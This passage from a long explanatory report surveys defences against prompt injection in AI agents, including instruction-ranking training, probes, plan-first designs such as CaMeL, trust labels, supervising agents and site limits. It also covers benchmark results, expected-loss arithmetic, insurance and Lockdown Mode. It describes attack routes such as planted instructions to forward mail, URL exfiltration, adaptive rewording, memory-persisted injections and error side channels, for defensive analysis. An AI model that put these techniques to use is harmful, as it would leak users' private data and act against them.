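Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and it recommends further layers of defence. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses poorly, such as background agents, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. For these, it is researching whether other AI agents could supervise them.

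In Anthropic's study, automated supervision blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, more than people did, but still let about one in nine through. Meta now uses a supervising agent in Muse, a personal assistant it launched in September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and has a browser the user can watch. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, a second agent called Sentinel monitors Muse's external activity, and sensitive operations need approval. In tests before the launch, prompt injections occasionally got past the guardrails.

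## Letting a model read without letting the text choose its actions

The Rule of Two assumes that once an agent reads a stranger's email, the stranger may control the agent until the session ends. Researchers have looked for designs that let the agent read the email and still act afterwards. Some use training and probes to make the model less likely to obey planted text. Others use ordinary software to limit what an attacker gains if the model does obey. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) favours the software approach, with the goal of making it impossible for untrusted text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

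Any of these methods can make an agent finish fewer ordinary tasks, so a lower attack success rate means little without the task completion rate from the same experiment. Many of the experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office software, a bank, a travel site and Slack. Its standard attack is a fixed text that presents the attacker's instruction as important.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

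A model follows the Model Spec's ranking of sources only if training has taught it to. Developers typically plant an instruction in a document, then train the model to respond as if the instruction weren't there. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier versions of this training. StruQ trains the model to imitate good responses, and SecAlign trains it to prefer a response that serves the user over one that serves the attacker. The model can't simply refuse when it sees something suspicious, because the same document holds information the user wants.

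*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with this training. A fixed attack succeeded against it in 9.0% of cases and against ordinary Llama in 11.9%. With no attack, Meta SecAlign completed 55% of tasks and Llama 10%, so Llama's attack rate may be low partly because it rarely managed to do anything. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a 96% success rate for adaptive attacks against the same defence.

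Training a model on more successful attacks doesn't always make it more resistant. A study by He and colleagues compared two attacking programs on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One succeeded 69% of the time and the other 33%. After training on the more successful program's attacks, the model was vulnerable to 47.5% of attacks of a new kind, compared with 27.5% after training on the other program's attacks. The researchers think the programs kept rephrasing a few tricks, so their own system rewards an attacking program for finding new ones. After training with this system, adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against three models, which still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before.

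### Probes on incoming content

A probe is often a small model that reads an email or web page before the agent does. If the probe detects an injected instruction, the software can remove the suspicious passage or withhold the whole text.

Harmless pages contain instructions too, such as a request to log in before checking out. Every task in *AgentDyn* includes a helpful instruction like this. With GPT-4o as the agent and a fixed attack, the probe PIGuard cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also cut task completion from 53.3% to 10.0%.

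PromptGuard 2, a probe from Meta, did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed, but attacks still succeeded in 27.2% of cases. When an attack was present, the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks, because the software discarded a tool's entire output if the probe found an injection in it. An attacker may therefore be able to stop such an agent from working without hijacking it.

### A separate reader that returns restricted values

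In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A planning model takes the user's request and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. The software stores the second model's answer under a label such as VAR1. The planning model can then have the software put the contents of VAR1 into an email without reading them.

Sometimes the planning model needs the answer to decide what to do next. The software can then restrict the reader's reply to a yes or no, a number, or a choice from a fixed list, none of which can contain an injected instruction.

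*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that checks three emails for a meeting request. The planning model uses the reader to check for one. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date, time and participants, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. A hostile email could create a bogus meeting, but it couldn't make the assistant forward the inbox.

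### Fixing the plan before reading

A plan-first system chooses its actions before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has a model write the plan as a short computer program. Separate software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user says, "Send Bob the file he asked for in his last email." A plan might be:

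1. Look up Bob's address in the user's contacts.
2. Fetch the latest email from that address.
3. Have the reader extract the name of the file that Bob wants.
4. Find the file with that name.
5. Send it to the address from step 1.

The system settles all five steps before it reads the email, which leaves the email with limited influence.

| Decision | What settles it | Can the email change it? |
|---|---|---|
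| Which actions to take, and in what order | The plan | No |
| Who receives the file | The user's contacts | No |
| Which file to send | The reader's answer | Yes |
| What the covering note says | The user's request, or the reader if it drafts the note | Only if the reader drafts it |

If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the assistant won't do it, because the plan has no such step. But a thief who has taken over Bob's account can name the salary spreadsheet in the email, and the assistant will send it to the thief while still following the plan.

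The plan's security depends on small details. Suppose step 2 searched for the name "Bob" instead of his address, and found an email from an impostor. The impostor could then choose which file was sent, but it would still go to the real Bob. If step 5 also replied to that email instead of using the address from the contacts, the impostor would get the file.

CaMeL can also check who is allowed to read a piece of data before sending it anywhere. If Bob isn't allowed to see the salary spreadsheet, the software blocks step 5. It also blocks a harmless file that the user hasn't yet shared with Bob, unless the user approves the exception. Another option is to make the reader choose from a list of files that Bob can already open.

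### Trust labels that follow the data

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, attaches labels to data as the agent works. One label records who could have written the data and another records who may read it. When the agent combines texts x and y, the labels combine as well:

possible writers of the result = writers of x, plus writers of y

permitted readers of the result = only people who may read both x and y

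In a simpler version, writers are either trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines text from both is untrusted. This resembles Biba's low-water mark, under which one stranger's email would lower the integrity level of the whole session. FIDES avoids that by keeping untrusted text in stored variables, so the planning model's context stays trusted until the model reads one of those variables.

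Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. In the Bob example, the policy could require that the decision to send and the recipient both be labeled trusted, but let the untrusted email determine which file to send, provided that Bob is allowed to read that file.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack tailored to the agent's tools. Against a plain agent, 152 injections succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. However, FIDES completed far fewer tasks when there was no attack, averaging 50% over the four settings compared with 84% for the plain agent. A plain agent under the same policy completed 42%, so storing untrusted text in variables recovered some of the loss.

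*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed plan and lets the agent choose each step as it goes, but checks where sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, come from. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model that sees only the user's request and other trusted information decides which sources may supply each value. For Bob's file, ROPE could accept a file name from an email that the mail system had verified as Bob's, but not from one that merely claimed to be from him.

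On *AgentDyn*, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, which starts from a plan and uses a model to judge departures from it, it completed 18.3% of tasks.

### Limits on websites and tool calls

A deployer can also restrict which sites an agent may use. Google described such a design for Chrome's browsing agent in December 2025. For each task, Chrome tracks which sites the agent may read and which of those it may also click and type on. A component that doesn't see the pages' content decides whether to add a site. If a hotel page embeds an advertisement from a site the agent isn't allowed to read, the model never sees the advertisement.

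These limits would stop a hotel page from sending the agent to the user's bank, as long as the bank had no part in the task, but they would not protect against a hostile review on the booking site, which the agent needs to read. By spring 2026, Google had not published a browser test showing how much protection the limits give or how many tasks they block.

*LivePI* tests a defence with two layers. One searches incoming text for patterns typical of prompt injection. The other compares each tool call with written rules, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent, attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls (1%), blocking one and sending eight for review.

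The researchers wrote seven of the rules specifically for the resources in their test, such as the cryptocurrency wallet, and did not let the attackers adapt. The ordinary tasks rarely used those resources, so a company whose staff handle payments all day should expect more interruptions. An attack also counted as stopped when the software sent it for review, but review protects the user only if the reviewer rejects it.

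### Comparing the costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences in the same experiment. An attacking program rewrote each injection over six rounds, with only the success rate of earlier versions as feedback. The table pools the results for GPT-4o-mini on 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 injection cases.

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
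|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Probe | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A model that removes injections | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | A plan, with a model judging changes | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Rules for each tool call | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Checks on where values came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program and data tracking | 26.3% | 0% | Under 0.5% |

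PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. Progent and ROPE were no less effective when the attacker adapted, and they lowered the task completion rate by only a few percentage points. The researchers who ran the test also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model that is highly vulnerable to injected instructions. A defence that reduces task completion is harder to justify for a more resistant model. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only about 1.8% of cases. Adding DRIFT lowered that to 1.5% and cut the share of tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

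CaMeL reduces the share of tasks a model completes, by amounts that vary greatly between tests. Narisetty and colleagues cite its designers' result with OpenAI's o3, which completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without, a loss of 7 points. The loss with GPT-4o-mini was 40 points. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 is much better at writing programs. In *AgentDyn*, CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models.

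That zero reflects the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues designed every task so that the agent would have to change its plan after reading something, such as a request for a code sent by email. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. A deployer could therefore estimate how much capability it would lose with a plan-first system by checking how many of its own users' requests an assistant could plan in full before opening anything.

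### Guarantees and measured rates

The measured rates for training and probes describe only the attacks that someone tried. A better attacker can change them quickly, as Gray Swan's stronger program did with Claude Opus 5. By contrast, if a plan has no step that forwards mail, no wording in an email can add one. The design guarantees this however easily the model is fooled, but the guarantee depends on several assumptions.

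The labels must be correct. Narisetty and colleagues point out that labelling schemes generally trust the user's input, which may include text pasted from a stranger. The policy must also cover the harmful action. ROPE's designers proved that a value found only in text an attacker could write cannot reach a parameter that the system guards by origin. The successful attacks on ROPE in the table do not contradict this proof, because a policy can be too permissive or leave a parameter unguarded.

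Data can leak even when every label is correct. CaMeL's designers showed that an attacker could learn something about private data from whether the program stopped with an error. Suppose a plan checks a private file and then loads a web page, but stops with an error if the file contains a certain word. The page's owner can tell whether the word was there by checking whether the page was loaded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the programming language, a restricted form of Python in which errors can change what a program does next.

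Some systems have a model write the rules that ordinary software enforces. In Progent, the software checks each tool call against these rules, but the model can loosen them during a task. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds agent security tools, attacked that model with an adaptive attack that presented harmful actions as routine steps someone had already approved. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The share of tasks completed under the fixed attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. They caution that their adaptive attack may have been weak.

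### False content and steps that depend on reading

Injected text can still corrupt a model's output even when it cannot choose the model's actions. When a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, a plan-first system sets the recipient before reading the calendar, but a hostile calendar entry can still change the schedule that gets sent. An email can also trick a separate reader model into returning an empty summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly left such harms out of scope. A deployer mainly worried about misleading summaries gains little from these designs.

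The other remaining difficulty is that some tasks require the text to determine the next action. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the assistant cannot plan until it has read the list, and anyone who can edit the list can add tasks to it. A reader limited to a fixed menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, can handle some of these tasks. But the text still determines which of those actions is taken, and the menu has to include every action the user might need. Asking the user to approve each action brings back the problem of people approving everything.

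*AutoDojo* shows that an attack's success depends heavily on how the user words the request. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, 63.9% when the agent had to find a detail such as an amount or a recipient, and 87.5% when the text determined the action itself. The pattern remained with PIGuard, where adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% of cases, because an injection doesn't have to look like an instruction when the user has asked the agent to follow whatever it finds. A user who has already read Bob's email can avoid some of the risk by asking the assistant to "send Bob the March budget", so that the email doesn't determine the action or its details.

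## Whether exposure can be turned into an expected loss

CaMeL stops nearly every injected action, but it also leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. To judge whether that is a good trade, a deployer has to compare the lost work with the harm avoided. Money is the obvious common unit:

net value of a channel = B − (N × a × s × L)

- B is what the channel is worth over some period, such as a month, after running costs.
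- N is the number of items the model reads through the channel in that period.
- a is the share of those items that are attacks.
- s is the share of those attacks that succeed.
- L is the average loss from a successful attack.

The model reads N × a attacks. Multiplying that number by s gives the expected number of successful attacks, and multiplying the result by L gives the expected loss. If B is larger than the expected loss, the channel gives a net benefit on average.

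### What deployers know about each term

A deployer can get N from the mail server's logs and estimate B by timing staff with and without the assistant. The other three terms are much harder to estimate.

For the web, the count that found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000 gives a lower bound on *a*. For email, the security firms that described campaigns in 2026 reported what attackers sent, and a deployer can't work out from that what share of its own mail carries an injection. The deployer could search old mail for hidden text, but would miss attacks written as ordinary office messages.

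Attack success rates are plentiful but hard to apply outside the setting where they were measured. VentureBeat compares OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with the 31.5% success rate per attempt that Anthropic reported for browser use. The tests differed too much for a direct comparison, because OpenAI tested known attacks on one channel, while Anthropic's attacker adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. It would therefore be a mistake to convert OpenAI's score into a 3.7% success rate and conclude that its model is eight times safer.

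The formula also requires s, the success rate among attacks the model has read. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) records separately whether the agent saw the planted text, because a low success rate is evidence of robustness only if the agent usually saw it. If an attack succeeds in 5 of 100 runs, but the agent opened the hostile message in only 10 of those runs, s is 50%.

L is probably the least certain term. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, cites IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. That average includes every kind of breach, and one stolen mailbox might cost far less. According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the potential damage scales directly with the permissions a user has granted. An average from other companies' incidents may therefore not fit a deployer whose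 assistant can reach more, or less, than theirs.

### A mail assistant that reads 10,000 messages a month

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten employees each receive 1,000 messages a month, and an assistant saves each of them two hours, worth $50 an hour, so B is $1,000. One message in 10,000 contains an injection, 0.5% of injections succeed, and each successful one costs $50,000 on average.

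expected loss = 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.005 × $50,000 = $250 a month

The assistant's net value is therefore $750 a month. The company should expect one successful attack about every 17 years.

Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even success rate:

s = B / (N × a × L) = $1,000 / (10,000 × 0.0001 × $50,000) = 2%

If more than 2% of attacks succeed, the assistant costs more than it saves. The next table changes one input at a time. The upper value for s is the rate at which email attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex in *LivePI*, and the upper value for L is IBM's average.

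| Input | Range | Net value at the low end | Net value at the high end | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, benefit | $500 to $2,000 | $250 | $1,750 | No |
| N, messages read | 8,000 to 12,000 | $800 | $700 | No |
| a, share that are attacks | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $998 | −$1,500 | Yes |
| s, success rate | 0.1% to 20% | $950 | −$9,000 | Yes |
| L, loss per success | $1,000 to $4.88 million | $995 | −$23,400 | Yes |

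Each of the three inputs that the company can't measure well can reverse the decision on its own, while the two it can measure well make little difference. The expected loss is one cent a month with those three inputs all at the low ends of their ranges, and $9.76 million a month with all three at the high ends.

A range that wide is useless as a forecast. The break-even rate is more helpful because it shows how good the company's defences have to be under different assumptions.

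| Attacks read per month | Break-even s if a success costs $5,000 | If it costs $50,000 | If it costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None: the assistant pays even if every attack succeeds | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Near the top left, the company can open the channel without knowing much about how well its model resists injected instructions. Near the bottom right, it needs the attack success rate to be below one in 5,000, and showing that would take a very large test.

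### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Suppose the company tests its assistant in 110 independent scenarios and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate of attacks is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^110. At a rate of 2.7%, it would happen only about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate it would happen less often, so 2.7% is the 95% upper limit on p.

If no events have occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons whose operations had so far produced no complications. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to check an automated scan of add-on skills for agents. They read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scan had judged benign and found no missed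 threats, so the scan's miss rate could still be as high as about 2.1%.

The company's break-even rate was 2%, so 110 scenarios without a failure would not be enough to show, at this level of confidence, that the assistant pays for itself. That would take about 150 scenarios without a failure, or about 15,000 if the break-even rate were 0.02%.

Those numbers assume independent trials. Anthropic's September 2026 browser test, which came after its tests with 129 environments, had 110 scenarios with ten attempts in each. Counting all 1,100 attempts would lower the limit to about 0.27%, but ten attempts at the same scenario are similar, so they provide much less information than ten separate scenarios would. Scenarios can also overlap if the testers reuse a few tricks.

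The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, for which the shortcut gives an upper limit of 0.05%. He warns that this record guarantees nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he still would not deploy a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. Gray Swan's stronger attacking program succeeded against Claude Opus 5, which is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

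Another mistake is to treat the upper limit as the estimate. If the company puts 2.7% into the formula, the expected loss is $1,350 and the assistant loses $350 a month. If it instead assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the test, the average rate after 110 failures is 1/112, or about 0.9%. The expected loss is then about $450 and the assistant earns $550 a month, so the company would make the opposite decision from the same test result.

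*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions for this reason. It recommends starting from what people already know, such as results for similar systems, and using the whole range of likely rates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several upper limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. A company that used cautious limits for a, s and L would get an expected loss far above what it had good reason to expect.

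Upper limits can also distort comparisons between defences. Suppose no attack gets past one defence in 30 trials, and three attacks in 100 get past another. Comparing the first defence's upper limit of about 10% with the second's measured rate of 3% would make the second look better, mainly because its testers ran more trials.

### When a few losses dominate the average

The $50,000 average in the example could come from very unequal losses. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $1,000 and 1% cost $4.88 million:

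0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $4,880,000 = $49,790

A company that had suffered 20 successful attacks would have an 82% chance of never having seen a large one. In that case, it would estimate L from its own records at $1,000, about fifty times too low. Waiting for more experience may not settle the question, because the losses that matter most may not appear in it.

An average also leaves out whether the company could survive the worst case. A large bank can absorb a $4.88 million loss, but the ten-person firm in the example might close. Insurers charge for this. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a premium with two parts:

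premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

θ is an ordinary margin, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for extreme losses. In their account, using an agent is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and whatever risk remains.

The mail assistant has a successful attack in about one month in 200, so all its losses fall within the worst 5% of months, and the average loss in those months is $250 / 0.05 = $5,000. With no ordinary margin and λ at 0.3, one of the values Xu and colleagues tried, the premium is $250 + 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,750. If a firm must insure the assistant at that price, an assistant that was worth $750 a month on average is no longer worth having.

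Insurance moves a loss to someone else without preventing it. Xu and colleagues also tested controls that sent an agent's actions for review when the expected saving justified the cost. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, these controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% while sending 18.8% of the tasks for review. The researchers assigned the dollar losses by rule rather than measuring them.

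### One attack on many customers

An insurer can normally charge less than the mail assistant's stand-alone premium by pooling many customers. If it insured 1,000 companies like the one in the example, and attacks on them were independent, it would expect five successful attacks a month, costing $250,000 in total. More than a dozen in one month would be very unusual.

But many companies use the same model, often inside the same product. Suppose instead that each month there is a 0.5% chance that someone finds an injection that works against all 1,000 at once. The average loss is still $250,000 a month, but most months cost nothing and about one in 200 costs $50 million.

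Xu and colleagues show that when a common failure can hit every customer, the average loss per customer stays uncertain however large the pool becomes. A company deciding about its own mailbox can mostly ignore this, since its expected loss is the same whether failures are shared or independent. For an insurer, or for the developer whose product all 1,000 companies use, this uncertainty may be the most important fact about the risk.

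*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds no product that covers losses correlated across many insured companies. Where insurers took any visible position on whether a product covered a threat, they claimed coverage 52.7% of the time, excluded the threat 19.7% of the time and left the matter unclear in the rest. These figures come from public statements, often marketing, and the contracts may cover less.

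An older cyber insurance policy may cover unauthorised access to a computer system, but it isn't obvious whether that includes a case where a stranger's email causes an authorised assistant to send out files.

Leung and colleagues also found no product that prices the lethal trifecta directly. They think a company should first remove one of its three parts, and that an insurer should check for this before offering cover. A deployer therefore can't use an insurance quote to estimate the expected loss from its own combination of channels.

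### Attackers respond to defences and to the prize

The formula treats a, s and L as independent, but attackers' choices link them. An attack is worth making if its chance of success times the payoff exceeds its cost. If a successful theft brings in $10,000, a mass email that costs one cent to send is profitable if it works more than once in a million times, while a $100 message tailored to one company has to work more than 1% of the time.

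If the company reduces the attack success rate s from 2% to 0.2%, tailored attacks stop being profitable, though mass emails continue. The attack rate a therefore falls too, and the formula understates the benefit of the defence. If the company then lets the assistant make payments and the prize rises to $100,000, tailored attacks become profitable again because they need to work only 0.1% of the time. An attack rate measured before the assistant could make payments would then be far too low.

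*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) raises the same difficulty for cybersecurity in general: attackers adapt to new defences, so models built on past data quickly become obsolete.

A deployer's choices also change several terms at once. In Choi's model, a firm deploys AI to an extent α and spends d on security. The chance of a breach is α / (α + d), and the damage grows with α and the AI's capability. If α and d both start at 1 and the firm doubles its deployment without spending more on security, the chance of a breach rises from one half to two thirds and the damage doubles, so the expected loss becomes about 2.7 times as large.

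Choi concludes that a better model can be a reason to deploy less if the firm gives more capable systems wider access and a breach would be very costly. The result is theoretical, and it no longer holds if the firm limits each system to the access its task requires.

### Scores for attack surface

Security engineers often measure a system's attack surface, the set of routes by which an attacker could get in or take data out, without trying to predict losses. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced an early measure for Windows that relied on an expert to decide what to count. Later measures use the ratio of the damage possible through each opening to the effort an attacker needs to use it. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* turns that ratio into a score from 0 to 1 and adds public records of known software weaknesses. To estimate an expected loss, a deployer would also need to know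 how often attackers exploit those weaknesses and how much loss results.

Researchers have adapted the idea to agents in several ways. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts the risky tools that an agent can see at each step, and also gives a version of the count weighted by severity. Hiding the mail assistant's sending tool while it summarizes would lower the count. The paper also measures how often an agent fails because the system hid a tool it needed, since hiding every tool would otherwise earn a perfect score.

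*SoK* (2026) proposes measuring the shortest path from untrusted input to a privileged action. A longer path is safer only if the extra steps stop some attacks, and an approval screen that everyone clicks through would lengthen the path without stopping any. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) combines probability, impact, privilege and persistence, where persistence is how long a weakness is likely to remain unfixed.

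Pandey and colleagues rated 6,309 agent skills separately on what they could do and on whether they seemed malicious. Seven in ten had at least one powerful ability, such as running commands or reading credentials, while about one in twenty looked like a threat. Most skills with powerful abilities therefore seemed to have been written without harmful intent. Counting these abilities shows a deployer where an attack could do damage, but it is little help in estimating a, the share of items that are attacks.

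OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. It starts with a standard severity score for the technical flaw, from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − severity) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (severity + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, and each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 0.97 if a working demonstration of the attack exists. Suppose a flaw in the mail assistant has a severity of 5 and the factors add up to 6. The uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91. Adding it to the severity gives a final score of 7.9 without mitigation, which OWASP classes as high. Strong mitigation multiplies that score by 0.67, which lowers it to 5.3, or medium.

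These scores can help a security team decide what to fix first, but they can't replace the expected loss. OWASP warns that the gap between 5 and 6 doesn't represent the same difference in financial loss as the gap between 9 and 10, and that averaging scores is meaningless. A defence that cut the success rate from 20% to 0.2% would reduce the expected loss a hundredfold, but the mitigation factor could lower the AIVSS score by at most a third. OWASP calls that limit provisional until organisations report how well mitigations work in real deployments.

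Few of these methods have much connection to actual incidents. Xu and colleagues come closest, having checked their categories of loss against 10,037 recorded security incidents and taken the scale of their dollar figures from 31 public cases. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged. But the researchers' own rules produced both the labels and the "correct" prices in their simulated portfolio, so the method's accuracy on that portfolio partly shows that it can reproduce those rules. Insurers have no settled claims for AI agents yet, as the paper acknowledges, so nobody can check any agent score or pricing method against what insurers have paid.

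### Decisions that need fewer numbers

Uncertain inputs can be entered as ranges instead of single numbers. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a leading method in cybersecurity, breaks a risk into factors and uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the loss in money. The simulation picks a value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. For the mail assistant, the output could be the share of runs in which the channel loses money and the size of the worst losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same technique with ranges from experts, though it models criminals who use AI to attack others.

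A simulation cannot make a guess about a more reliable. It can show which guess matters most, and whether the decision depends on it.

Comparing two configurations avoids part of the problem, because both face the same attackers. Suppose the company required a person to approve every email the assistant sends outside the firm. Reviewing the emails takes time, so B falls from $1,000 to $850. An injection still influences the assistant 0.5% of the time, but it can now do little more than distort a summary, at an average cost of $2,000.

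| | Sends freely | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per month | $1,000 | $850 |
| Expected loss per attack | $250 | $10 |
| Net value with one attack a month | $750 | $840 |

Approval costs $150 a month and saves $240 per attack, so it is worth having if the company receives more than about 0.6 attacks a month, or one every seven weeks. The company still doesn't know its attack rate, but it may find it easier to judge whether the rate is above that threshold than to estimate it exactly. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch bad emails, which they may not do. A change in attacker can also reverse a comparison, as happened when Gray Swan strengthened its attacks on Claude models.

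A firm limit on losses removes the need to estimate a and s. If the only harmful thing an assistant can do is issue refunds, and the payment system caps total refunds at $800 a month, then an assistant worth $1,000 a month is worth having even if every attack succeeds. A limit on each refund would not be enough, since an attacker could request many. Such a limit is much harder to set for private data, because one message can leak a whole customer list and nobody can undo the leak.

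To estimate s, a deployer can run its own attacks on the set-up it plans to use, with its staff's usual requests. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that moving the same attack text to a different place nearly doubled its success rate in one test of GPT-4o. An attack that fails in the body of an email might work in an attachment or a calendar note, so the testers should try each place where a stranger can write and record whether the assistant read the text.

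Testers should also revise attacks that fail, and count each scenario once, as breached or not. To use the share of scenarios breached in the formula, the company has to replace N × a, the number of hostile messages, with the number of attackers likely to put in as much effort as the testers did.

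## How deployers decide which channels to open

Few deployers could calculate the expected loss from a channel, because that requires an attack rate they can't measure. Often a channel is open only because a product company made that the default and nobody changed it.

Up to three parties decide whether a channel is open. The product company builds the channel and sets the default. In an organisation, an administrator can turn it off, narrow it or limit it to certain staff. The user then connects an account, uploads a file or clicks "allow".

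| Decider | Knows most about | Knows least about | Likely loss from a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product company | How its model and safeguards performed in tests | What each customer's mail and files contain | Repairs, reputation and customers |
| Administrator | Which data staff can reach, and which teams deal with strangers | How well the product resists new attacks | The organisation's data and money |
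| User | The task, and which requests look odd | Hidden text, and what the other two have switched on | Private data, or trouble at work |

The party that knows the most about a model's weaknesses usually loses the least from any one theft. Meta does have some money at stake, because it pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user of its personal agent (Sheasha, 2026, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*). But that money goes to the researcher who reports the flaw, and a user who loses a mailbox gets nothing from the scheme.

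When a mailbox leaks, people who wrote to the user can lose privacy too, even though they had no say in whether the model could read it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raises the same concern about what Muse may remember of its users' friends, family and contacts.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that trades capability for security. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education and healthcare customers, and in June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts. OpenAI intended it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

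Suppose a user uploads a confidential contract and asks ChatGPT how its terms compare with those of rival suppliers. One supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to load a URL that includes the contract price. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the price never reaches the attacker.

The other restrictions follow the same logic. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists them:

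- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis.
- Deep research and agent mode are off.

These limits are part of the software and don't depend on a model noticing the attack. Willison (2026) praised the design for that reason.

The mode does much less to keep injected instructions from reaching the model. Users can still upload files, ChatGPT's memory works as before, and a cached page can contain planted text. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. In the example, text on the supplier's page could not leak the price, but it could still lead ChatGPT to recommend that supplier.

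Memory may also weaken Lockdown Mode's protection over time. Personal users can switch the mode off for a single chat. If ChatGPT saved a planted instruction to memory during a locked chat, that instruction could resurface in an unlocked one, where ChatGPT can send data out. Piet and colleagues showed a delayed attack of this kind on an email assistant, though nobody has reported one against Lockdown Mode.

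Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who turns it on and then opens a stranger's project in Codex is as exposed as they would be without it.

### How OpenAI grades apps and actions

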